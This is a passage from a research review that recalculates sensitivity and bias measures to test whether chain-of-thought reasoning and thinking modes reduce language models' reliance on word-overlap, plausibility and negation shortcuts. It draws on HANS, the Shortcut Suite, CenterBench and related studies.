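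Instruction tuning can change a score considerably while model size stays the same. In Mueller and colleagues' results without reasoning, Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned PaLM, had a balanced accuracy almost ten points below PaLM's. All of the loss was on non-entailed items, so in this case the additional training made the model more likely to answer yes.

Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show the effect of reasoning unless the same model answers both with and without it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison on these tests for the newest models, or even HANS or PAWS scores for a leading 2026 model answering without reasoning. The HANS scores published in 2026 come from small or older models, such as BERT-base, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The claim that today's largest models get these items right without writing out their reasoning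 is therefore extrapolated from GPT-4o and other models of its time.

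## Better judgement or a changed preference for one answer

Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items can rise because a model distinguishes entailment from non-entailment better, or only because it outputs "entailment" less often. Researchers on every side of the dispute cite this accuracy, so they need to know which caused the rise.

### Measuring judgement and preference separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain yes/no decisions, has a separate measure for each. On HANS, a hit is the answer "entailment" on an entailed item, and a false alarm is the same answer on a non-entailed item. The hit rate is therefore the accuracy on entailed items, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the accuracy on non-entailed items. The two measures are

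d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ · [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and it rises as the model gets better at distinguishing them. The criterion, c, measures the preference for one answer. It is negative if the model favours "entailment" and positive if it favours the other answer.

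On the constituent items of the Shortcut Suite, GPT-4 without reasoning had 96.7% hits and 20.0% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.84 − (−0.84) = 2.68. With reasoning, it had 96.0% hits and 6.0% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 3.31.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. They tested whether models call an external tool at the right times. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (65% and 64%), but they need opposite corrections because gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

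The example also shows a limit of balanced accuracy. A change of preference can affect the balanced accuracy of any model that does more than guess. For a given d′, balanced accuracy is highest when c is zero and falls as the model favours either answer more strongly.

### The Shortcut Suite recalculated

Yuan et al. and Mueller et al. published accuracy for each label but not d′ or c, so the values below were calculated from their percentages for this report. The table covers five zero-shot cases from the Shortcut Suite, first without written reasoning and then with it.

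| Model and HANS set | Non-entailed accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, constituent | 80.0 → 94.0 | 88.4 → 95.0 | 2.68 → 3.31 | −0.50 → −0.10 |
| GPT-4, subsequence | 73.5 → 61.3 | 84.7 → 79.7 | 2.36 → 2.34 | −0.55 → −0.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, constituent | 0.8 → 41.7 | 48.4 → 47.8 | −0.67 → −0.11 | −2.07 → −0.15 |
| Gemini-Pro, subsequence | 48.6 → 56.3 | 68.6 → 61.1 | 1.17 → 0.57 | −0.62 → −0.13 |
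| Mistral-7B, subsequence | 73.9 → 63.5 | 65.9 → 73.6 | 0.84 → 1.33 | 0.22 → −0.32 |

The d′ values confirm that GPT-4 got better at judging the constituent items, while LLaMA2-13B's gain of 40.9 points came from a changed preference for one answer. LLaMA2-13B's d′ was negative with and without reasoning, meaning that it answered "entailment" at a slightly higher rate on items where that was wrong than on items where it was right.

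For Gemini-Pro and Mistral-7B, accuracy on the non-entailed items moved in the opposite direction from d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of item apart. Gemini-Pro gained almost eight points on the non-entailed items while its d′ fell by half. Mistral-7B lost ten points on them, which looks like heavier reliance on the shortcut, but it gained almost 26 points on the entailed items and its d′ rose.

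On the subsequence items, GPT-4's balanced accuracy fell by five points, but its d′ hardly changed. On the signal-detection account, GPT-4 distinguished entailment from non-entailment about as well as before but became more likely to answer "entailment". With the same d′ and no preference for either answer, it would have scored about 88%.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for entailment is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of item. This may not hold for HANS, because each set has only ten templates and a model may get one almost always right and another almost always wrong. The z function also magnifies small differences between rates near 0% or 100%. Conclusions are therefore safest when d′ and balanced accuracy agree.

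Averaging balanced accuracy over the three HANS sets gives an overall result for each model:

| Model | Zero-shot: without → with reasoning | MNLI demonstrations: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.5 → 90.6 | 90.8 → 89.9 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73.6 → 69.8 | 74.2 → 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63.0 → 65.2 | 58.8 → 68.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 56.0 → 59.3 | 51.3 → 64.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 57.3 → 56.5 | 58.4 → 53.0 |
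| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 53.7 → 53.3 | 57.3 → 54.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8 → 74.7 | 70.0 → 63.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 53.2 → 54.2 | 50.0 → 52.6 |

Without demonstrations, reasoning raised 12 of the 24 underlying scores and lowered the other 12, for an average gain of one point. Mistral-7B improved on all three sets, which is the best evidence here that reasoning can help a model judge. GPT-4's average didn't change, because its gain on constituent items cancelled its losses on the other two sets.

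With demonstrations, reasoning raised 16 of the 24 accuracies on non-entailed items but only 10 of the 24 balanced accuracies. Average balanced accuracy rose for three of the eight models and fell for the other five. The three that improved had answered "entailment" most often without reasoning, on between 85% and 100% of items, so reasoning may have helped them mainly by stopping them from giving the same answer almost every time.

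### Hand-written reasoning and the answer "yes"

The same calculation changes the interpretation of Mueller and colleagues' experiment, in which hand-written descriptions of sentence structure lowered most models' accuracy on non-entailed items. The table again gives values without reasoning, then with it. It leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, and also text-davinci-003 and Flan-PaLM because z is infinite at 100%.

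| Model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 1.07 → 0.27 | 0.38 → −2.19 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 2.28 → 2.11 | −0.26 → −0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 1.92 → 2.06 | 0.38 → −0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 2.24 → 2.08 | −0.76 → −0.84 |
| PaLM | 2.31 → 2.45 | −0.90 → −1.10 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2.02 → 2.08 | −0.54 → −1.01 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 1.72 → 1.27 | −0.37 → 0.17 |

With 300 items per label, a change in d′ of less than about 0.4 could be due to chance. Only text-davinci-001 and CodeLlama changed by more than that, and both got worse. Text-davinci-001 fell to chance-level performance by answering "yes" to nearly everything. In the other five models, d′ changed by less than 0.2 while c fell, so they became more inclined to say "yes" without clearly losing the ability to tell the items apart. GPT-4's small fall in balanced accuracy reflects this shift towards "yes".

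GPT-3.5-Turbo is missing because its scores with reasoning, 8% and 9% on the two labels, probably reflect replies with no usable label. These replies count as errors on both kinds of item, so a formatting problem can look like poor reasoning.

HANS alone can't show whether the shift in c comes from greater reliance on the heuristics, as Mueller and colleagues conclude, or from a general readiness to say "yes". Every HANS hypothesis reuses the premise's words, so separating the two explanations requires items with little word overlap. If the extra "yes" answers also appear on those items, the preference is general. Mueller and colleagues used only HANS items in this part of their study.

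Yuan and colleagues examined ordinary items, but only for the zero-shot prompt without reasoning. On their Standard set, where the three labels are equally common, LLaMA2-13B and ChatGLM3 favoured "entailment", while GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B favoured "neutral". So LLaMA2-13B's very poor score on the non-entailed constituent items came partly from a preference for "entailment" that it also showed on ordinary items.

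### Meaning graphs that make GPT-4o say "no"

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* makes this comparison with ordinary items, but it adds information to the prompt instead of asking for written reasoning. It gives GPT-4o each sentence along with its Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom, produced by a separate program. If written reasoning works because it spells out the structure, the graphs should help too.

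The graphs raised GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87%, but on MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The paper attributes both changes to GPT-4o answering "no" more often with the graphs, 1,759 more times on the 30,000 HANS items and 2,274 more times on the roughly 10,000 MNLI items. Giving it five demonstrations made little difference.

Accuracy on HANS rose five points, which means that about nine in ten of the extra "no" answers fell on non-entailed items. Random extra "no" answers would have been spread evenly over the entailed and non-entailed halves and left accuracy unchanged. On MNLI, most of the extra "no" answers must have been wrong.

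A new surface cue would account for both results. Two sentences can mean the same thing and have very different graphs. In the paper's example, the premise says that "everything you're looking for is available" in a shopping mall and the hypothesis says that everything can be found inside one, but their graphs score only 27.7 out of 100 for similarity. Crowd workers often paraphrase, so a difference between graphs is a poor sign of non-entailment on MNLI. HANS pairs use nearly the same words, so a difference there usually reflects a real difference in meaning. A model that answers "no" when the graphs differ will therefore do better on HANS without understanding the sentences better. The paper's statistical analysis fits this explanation, since graph similarity had a larger effect on GPT-4o's answers than on the correct labels.

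This also complicates d′, which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of item. A shortcut that happens to give the right answers can separate them too.

The preference for "non-entailment" dominated when the paper's BERT model was trained on sentences and graphs together. The model gave that answer on about 87% of HANS items and scored 47%, below chance. It even answered that "Clearly the bankers waited" does not entail "The bankers waited".

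### When reasoning reverses the error

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found that ChatGPT answered "neutral" more often when they asked it to reason. Each of their test sets contains one kind of inference with one correct label. In some, the hypothesis replaces part of the premise with "someone" or "something". For example, a sentence about Crown Princess Mary giving birth entails that someone gave birth. Others add a word such as "allegedly", which removes the entailment.

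They then put the premises inside longer sentences. The original statement is still true after "She realized that", so the entailment still holds, but it doesn't hold after "I hope". Human annotators got 97.55% of a sample right. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in per cent when it answered in one word and when the prompt added "Let's think step by step".

| Test set | Correct label | One-word answer | With reasoning |
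|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" or "something" in the hypothesis | Entailment | 53.0 | 7.0 |
| The same, after "realized that" and similar phrases | Entailment | 72.3 | 8.0 |
| The same, after "hope" and similar verbs | Neutral | 40.0 | 99.0 |
| "Allegedly" and similar adverbs | Neutral | 9.1 | 46.6 |

With reasoning, ChatGPT nearly always said "neutral" on the sentences with "hope", which was correct, but it also said "neutral" on 91% of the sentences with "realized that", where the correct answer was "entailment". Basmov and colleagues write that reasoning reversed the model's tendency regardless of the correct label. Across their 11 test sets, average accuracy fell from 56% to 21% on the four labelled "entailment" and rose from 26% to 63% on the seven labelled "neutral". The mean of those two averages, calculated for this report, rose only from 41% to 42%.

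The written reasoning suggests why. ChatGPT often treated "someone" as a particular unnamed person. It answered that "Mary lent him money" does not entail "Someone lent him money" because "someone" might mean a person other than Mary. When asked to analyse an obvious inference, it produced a reason for doubt that might not have come up in a one-word answer.

Basmov and colleagues checked 55 explanations by hand. In about 24%, both the reasoning and the answer were right, and in another 24% the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. In half, both were wrong. ChatGPT sometimes mentioned the "realized" or "hope" phrase but never based its decision on it, so all its correct answers on the "hope" sentences in this sample came from bad reasoning. The sample is small, and they tried reasoning only with this 2023 model. They also tested ChatGPT on part of HANS and found that word overlap did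 not strongly bias it towards "entailment", so these results concern its answer preference more than the overlap shortcut.

### A bare instruction against MNLI demonstrations

Reasoning thus made ChatGPT answer "entailment" less often in one study and made most models answer "yes" more often in another. Differences in the prompts probably explain this. Basmov and colleagues gave a bare instruction and offered "neutral" as an answer for cases where one can't tell. Mueller and colleagues gave eight MNLI demonstrations with descriptions in which matching roles led to the answer "yes", and offered no third option.

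The Shortcut Suite has both types of prompt for the same models and items. These are averages in per cent over its eight models and three HANS sets:

| Prompt | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Answered "entailment" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no reasoning | 76.7 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| Instruction only, reasoning | 73.6 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| MNLI demonstrations, no reasoning | 88.8 | 38.9 | 74.9 | 63.8 |
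| MNLI demonstrations, reasoning | 81.8 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

The share of "entailment" answers, which should be 50%, ranges from 58% to 75%, while balanced accuracy stays within two points. On average, both the demonstrations and the reasoning changed the models' preferred answer far more than the quality of their judgement. The demonstrations had the larger effect, in the opposite direction to the reasoning. Individual models, such as Mistral-7B, had real gains and losses that the averages don't show.

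GPT-3.5-Turbo is a clear case of a changed preference for one answer. On the non-entailed constituent items, it scored 40.2% with no demonstrations, 9.3% with three from MNLI and 35.0% with three from the constituent set itself. The MNLI demonstrations lowered this score by 31 points but lowered balanced accuracy by less than a point. With them, the model answered "entailment" on 94% of the constituent items, entailed or not, compared with 64% before. ChatGLM3 answered "entailment" on every HANS item once it had seen the demonstrations.

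It is less clear why MNLI pairs have this effect. The models might pick up the overlap cue from them, or they might copy whichever label is common among the three examples. Smith and colleagues found this kind of copying in Megatron-Turing, but Yuan and colleagues don't report the labels of the examples they drew. Demonstrations can also improve judgement a little, as those from the constituent set did.

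The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Basmov and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase their instruction, its accuracy on one test set fell from 42% to 8% with one version and to 37% with another, though all three versions ask the same thing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in English, changing a neutral choice between A and B to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. The yes/no format is therefore unlikely to have caused the extra "yes" answers in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, and the role-matching descriptions are a more likely cause.

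Newer studies outside NLI also find that prompts mainly change a model's preference for one answer. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 13 models and eight families of prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that attempts to bias a model's judgement mainly shifted its criterion and left its sensitivity roughly unchanged. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion of several models by changing the models' internal activity, with no significant change in sensitivity on their test.

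Reasoning can also change the preferred answer in recent models. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all of them do. More thinking lowered GPT-5's rate of "yes" answers by 20.6 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 21.2 points. But when the researchers replaced yes and no with a choice among three options, more thinking made Claude choose the "some but not all" reading less often, by 5.1 points. The three-option version also asked what follows from the sentence rather than what the speaker believes, so the new answer options may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, because Claude's shift reversed with the format, it is weak evidence of a change in understanding.

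### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experiment would have to give the same model the same items and demonstrations, vary only whether it writes out reasoning, and report accuracy for each label. Existing studies each meet part of this standard. Mueller and colleagues kept the demonstrations constant and reported accuracy for each label, but their added descriptions also taught a particular way of matching roles. Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot comparison uses no demonstrations, but its reasoning prompt differs from the direct prompt in wording and output format. He and colleagues used the same eight demonstrations with and without explanations and repeated the test over four draws, but published only overall accuracy on HANS.

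Three additions would make the result easier to interpret. Counting replies with no usable label separately would keep a collapse like GPT-3.5-Turbo's from being mistaken for a failure of judgement. Including ordinary pairs with little word overlap would show whether a shift towards "entailment" is general or depends on matching words. Asking some questions in reverse would also help. Dong and colleagues did this with questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means the model should act. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" explained almost all of the apparent reluctance to act. An NLI version could ask whether the hypothesis might be false even though the premise is true.

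If researchers can read a model's probabilities, they can also avoid the criterion by computing how often a randomly chosen entailed item gets a higher probability of "entailment" than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. This figure, the AUC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it doesn't change if the model becomes uniformly more inclined to give one answer. In the reasoning condition, they would read the probabilities after the model has written its reasoning and just before it gives the label. No one appears to have published such a comparison on HANS for the models of 2023 or 2026.

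## The same model with and without thinking

In many recent models, the user can switch thinking off without changing the model's weights. If accuracy rises with thinking on, a larger model or better pretraining can't be the reason, so this comparison is the most direct test of whether a gain comes from reasoning or from scale. Researchers also don't need to write worked examples, which may themselves teach the model a rule, as the role-matching descriptions of Mueller and colleagues probably did.

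### What the switch changes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have a switch that turns thinking on or off. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning in a marked block and then answers. With thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty block, and the model continues from there. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the developers trained Qwen3 to answer directly after an empty block. The switch therefore selects between two trained behaviours, so a difference in scores may not be due to the reasoning text alone.

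The measured effect also depends on how long the model thinks. When Kou and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether "some" implies "not all", full-length thinking lowered the share of "yes" answers by 28 points, but stopping the thinking after 128 tokens raised it by 37 points. A comparison with and without thinking at one length could therefore give the opposite result at another.

Some pairs that look like one model with thinking on and off are two models with different training. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, share a base model but were trained differently afterward. The same is true of the "think" and "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1 that Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compare in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* Such pairs hold size constant but not training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know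 How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, find that what a model gains from this later training depends on the training method. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test on astronomical images, leaves Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash out of its on/off comparison because they are different models.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, label one DeepSeek-R1-32B setting "non-thinking", but the model still reasons in it. The setting only turns off the accounting of the model's reasoning text. Researchers can't turn off thinking in several OpenAI models, so they compare low with high reasoning effort.

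### CenterBench

The most detailed comparison on sentence structure is CenterBench, which Madhusudan, Chen and Emami introduced in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025, revised 2026). Its sentences nest clauses inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one level of nesting, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two. At level six, seven nouns come before seven verbs, and the reader has to pair the last noun with the first verb and work outwards.

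CenterBench has 360 sentences, 30 plausible and 30 implausible at each of six levels. To make the implausible ones, Madhusudan and colleagues gave each noun a verb that suits another noun in the sentence, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". The two versions have the same grammar but use different words. A model that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both, while one that relies on what usually happens should do worse on the implausible sentences.

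Each noun gets six questions, for a total of 9,720. Two "easy" questions ask who did what, such as "What did the dog do?" Two "medium" questions ask how many entities the sentence contains and what an entity described by an event did (for example, the entity that was startled). Two "hard" questions ask what events led to an action and what resulted from an entity's involvement.

The table gives accuracy in per cent over all questions, which is the average of the published scores for the three equal-sized groups. The gap is accuracy on plausible sentences minus accuracy on implausible ones.

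| Model | Level 1, plausible | Level 1, implausible | Level 6, plausible | Level 6, implausible | Gap at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 79.8 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 89.2 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 74.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 79.9 | 79.7 | 36.2 | 24.3 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 82.2 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 |
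| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 76.8 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 15.5 |

At level six, thinking raised Claude's and Gemini's scores by 25 to 36 points with no change in weights. This is strong evidence that written reasoning can help a model with complex sentences. At level one there was much less to gain, and Gemini lost almost five points on the implausible sentences.

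Thinking didn't reliably narrow the gap, however. At level six it shrank for Claude, grew slightly for Gemini, and was larger for R1 than for V3. Averaging the gap over all six levels for each group of questions gives a more useful picture (in percentage points, without thinking and then with it):

| Model | Who did what (easy) | Counting and nested reference (medium) | Causes and consequences (hard) |
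|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 → 4 | 0 → 13 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 → 6 | 4 → 25 | 3 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 19 → 9 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 5 |

The "who did what" questions are the closest to HANS, and on these the gap between plausible and implausible sentences shrank in all three comparisons. At level six, Claude's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 91.9% on the implausible sentences and from 80.9% to 94.6% on the plausible ones. We would expect this if reasoning led the model to work out the grammar instead of guessing from word meanings.

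Extra nouns may explain the wider gap on the medium questions, though no one seems to have checked. Half of those questions ask for the number of entities, and many of the implausible sentences contain verb phrases with an extra noun, such as "read rights to" or "blared the siren at". A model that thinks at length about what counts as an entity may include the rights or the siren. In a plausible sentence ending in "prepared his case", all the thinking models counted the case and answered four, but the answer key has three. Madhusudan and colleagues call this overthinking, though at one point they describe four as the correct answer.

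Without thinking, Claude got only 44.5% of the hard questions right on plausible level-one sentences, which are easy to parse. Many of its other answers may have been marked wrong for their form, because the prompt required the sentence's exact wording, and "none" where an action had no consequence. Thinking raised the score to 73.3%, perhaps partly by helping Claude follow these instructions.

Madhusudan and colleagues also report median gaps without thinking of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. These are hard to reconcile with their detailed scores, in which the average gaps are about 8, 10 and 9 points. The medians make Claude look the most dependent on plausibility, but its average gap is the smallest of the three.

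### When the plausible reading wins

In some of the written reasoning, a model chose the plausible reading over the grammatical one. Grammatically, one level-six sentence about vehicles means that the bicycle orbited the ambulance and the ambulance cycled around the train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", reasoning that this verb made sense with a bicycle.

In a level-four sentence, a photographer seats a police officer, who photographs a teacher, who reads a mailman his rights. The mailman lectures a waiter, and the waiter delivers mail. The sentence names these people in reverse order, starting with the waiter, before it gives any of the verbs. The correct answer to the question of who read rights to the mailman is the teacher. Gemini reasoned that the police officer read rights to the teacher and that the teacher lectured the mailman, which matches the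 usual work of police officers and teachers. It then found nobody who had read rights to the mailman and gave no answer. Madhusudan and colleagues classify this as a refusal to report an odd relationship, but the refusal followed from Gemini's misreading of the sentence.

On the same question, Claude worked outwards from the innermost clause and got the right answer, "the teacher", in 601 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer after 3,498 tokens, partly by guessing what the questioner wanted. Scoring only the answers would miss this difference. The examples show that a model can use a shortcut in its reasoning, but not how often this happens.

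### Plausibility is not word overlap

CenterBench tests whether models rely on plausibility, while HANS tests whether they rely on word overlap. Judging plausibility takes knowledge of the world, such as that police officers read people their rights, but matching words does not. The vocabulary of HANS largely removes plausibility as a cue. In CenterBench, the right and wrong answers to a "who did what" question usually both come from the sentence, so overlap is little help in choosing between them.

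Reasoning could therefore weaken the word-overlap shortcut but not the plausibility shortcut. A model that correctly restates who did what should notice when the overlap is misleading, but plausibility can distort the restatement, as it did in Gemini's reasoning.

CenterBench has one advantage over HANS for judging the effect of reasoning. Most of its questions are open-ended, so a model can't raise its score just by answering "non-entailment" more often.

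### Sentences built like those in HANS

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) provide closer evidence in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They asked 31 models questions about difficult sentences, including garden-path sentences, which lead a reader towards a wrong first interpretation. Three of their garden-path types also appear among the subsequence items of HANS. For example, "The policeman saw the lights were off" contains "The policeman saw the lights" but doesn't imply that he saw them. Answering "yes" to "Did the policeman see the lights?" is the same mistake as following the subsequence heuristic.

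The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without thinking and then with it. For GPT-5, the two figures are for low and high effort. The second figure in each pair is the first plus the published change.

| Sentence and question | Answer | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 32 → 87 | 12 → 14 | 28 → 1 |
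| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 45 → 92 | 10 → 42 | 33 → 50 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | No | 65 → 94 | 34 → 69 | 38 → 61 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 83 → 82 | 79 → 77 | 56 → 65 |

GPT-5 gained 29 to 55 points on the three types shared with HANS. Because the answer to all three is "no", a general shift towards "no" could have produced the same gains. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on the sentence type in the last row, where the answer is "yes", which is evidence against such a shift. This is only a partial control, because those sentences are difficult for a different reason.

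Thinking seems to have shifted Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, toward answering "yes" to almost everything. With thinking on, its scores fell to between 1% and 14% on the four garden-path types in the study and rose from 51% to 92% on the head-injury type.

Qwen3-8B improved on two garden-path types but fell to 1% on sentences like the one about the deer. It may have reasoned from the situation, since a man hunting when a deer runs off was probably hunting the deer. If so, this is the same problem seen in Gemini's reasoning about the bicycle.

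Averaged over the study's seven sentence types, thinking lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 26 points and raised the larger Qwen3 models' accuracy by 6 to 18 points. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that thinking helps only once a model is strong enough. This fits the Llama 3 results in the Shortcut Suite, where reasoning raised the larger model's average HANS score and lowered the smaller one's. Each type has only about 40 sentence pairs, and the researchers ran each model once with thinking but averaged its results over eight prompts without it.

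### NLI tests with thinking on and off

No one appears to have published HANS, PAWS or ANLI scores, by label or overall, for a current Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen model with thinking on and off. Honda and Oka ran DeepSeek-R1-8B on all three tests, but varied the explanations in its prompt, not its thinking mode. The closest results come from other tests in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

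In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on 24 forms of syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Traditional and modern logic both accept 15 of the forms. Only traditional logic accepts the other nine, which assume that a statement about "all" members of a class implies that the class has members. For example, "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that some unicorns are hairy only if unicorns exist.

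We can calculate the acceptance rate for each group from the two overall accuracies that Zang and colleagues report. On the English items about things that exist, Qwen3-8B accepted about 94% of the undisputed arguments without thinking and 100% with it. For the disputed arguments, acceptance fell from 71% to 6%. Thinking therefore made the model apply a different standard of validity rather than simply reject more arguments. Whether this counts as progress depends on the scoring, since accuracy rose from 70% to 98% by modern logic but fell from 85% to 65% by traditional logic.

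Zang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of models without thinking, but this produced only part of the shift. So results from prompted reasoning, like those in the Shortcut Suite, may not predict the effects of a thinking mode.

*DERELAB* (2026) examines conclusions that hold by default but can change with new information. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, models showed a significant confirmation bias when updating their beliefs. On default reasoning, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking showed almost no such bias. That fits the idea that reasoning weakens a prior preference, but this bias favours an earlier belief and is unrelated to word overlap.

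*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares performance with and without thinking on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 points on reading comprehension. The paper infers that thinking helps more with inference than with understanding text. But on a smaller test, Claude got 96.3% of the reading questions right without thinking, so it may have had little room to improve. HANS involves both skills, and a strong model may have just as little room to improve there.

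### When thinking lowers a high score

SyntaxBench shows that thinking can also lower a high score. Larni and colleagues gave models simple tasks about the characters in a string, such as deciding whether it is a palindrome (the same read forwards and backwards). The table gives Qwen3.6-27B's percentage accuracy on the palindrome task.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
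|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four examples, turning thinking on lowered accuracy on palindromes from 90.8% to 77.3%, while accuracy on other strings stayed at nearly 100%. The drop may mean only that the model became more inclined to say "no". Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on tasks where its scores were nearly perfect.

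Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning disrupts more than it helps on tasks a model can already do. But when the prompt had no examples, thinking raised Qwen's score even though the model was already right 92% of the time. A high starting score therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the examples must have played some part.

The parallel with HANS is limited because models receive text as tokens that often span several characters, which makes spelling tasks hard in a way that comparing two sentences isn't. Still, the effect of thinking on palindromes changed direction depending on whether the prompt included demonstrations, which is a reason to test thinking on HANS both with and without them.

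## Negation words

A model can make two opposite errors with negation. It can treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, an association that crowd workers' habits left in the NLI training data, and so change its answer when someone adds an irrelevant "not". Or it can fail to work out how negation affects the meaning, and so keep its answer when someone adds a relevant "not". A good score on a test for one error is therefore weak evidence that the model avoids the other, and written reasoning could help with either error, both or neither.

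### Adding "and green is not red"

The negation set of the Shortcut Suite tests whether models rely on negation words. Yuan and colleagues added one of six randomly chosen clauses, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle", to the hypothesis of each Standard pair. They treat all six clauses as true in any situation, so the correct label stays the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Standard pairs, then on the same pairs with the added clause.

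| Model | Zero-shot, no reasoning | Zero-shot, reasoning | Few-shot, no reasoning | Few-shot, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 → 54.3 | 81.3 → 58.3 | 83.9 → 49.7 | 83.0 → 67.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 → 53.1 | 72.7 → 65.2 | 77.9 → 45.6 | 72.4 → 63.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 → 39.8 | 64.7 → 51.5 | 61.7 → 50.0 | 71.7 → 53.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7 → 52.4 | 60.3 → 56.6 | 57.8 → 45.2 | 70.9 → 58.5 |
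| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 → 54.6 | 56.3 → 49.2 | 59.1 → 50.3 | 60.6 → 47.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 42.1 → 37.7 | 48.0 → 43.8 | 40.2 → 37.0 | 43.8 → 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 → 38.1 | 69.6 → 46.3 | 63.9 → 40.9 | 67.6 → 50.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0 → 32.8 | 48.9 → 39.1 | 35.6 → 32.5 | 40.0 → 34.8 |
| Average | 57.8 → 45.4 | 62.7 → 51.2 | 60.0 → 43.9 | 63.8 → 51.8 |

Reasoning raised the score on the negation set for seven of the eight models, both with and without demonstrations. But it also raised most models' scores on the Standard pairs, so the drop from Standard to negation is a better measure of how much the added clause hurts performance. Reasoning reduced the average drop from 16.1 points to 11.9 with demonstrations, but only from 12.4 to 11.5 without them.

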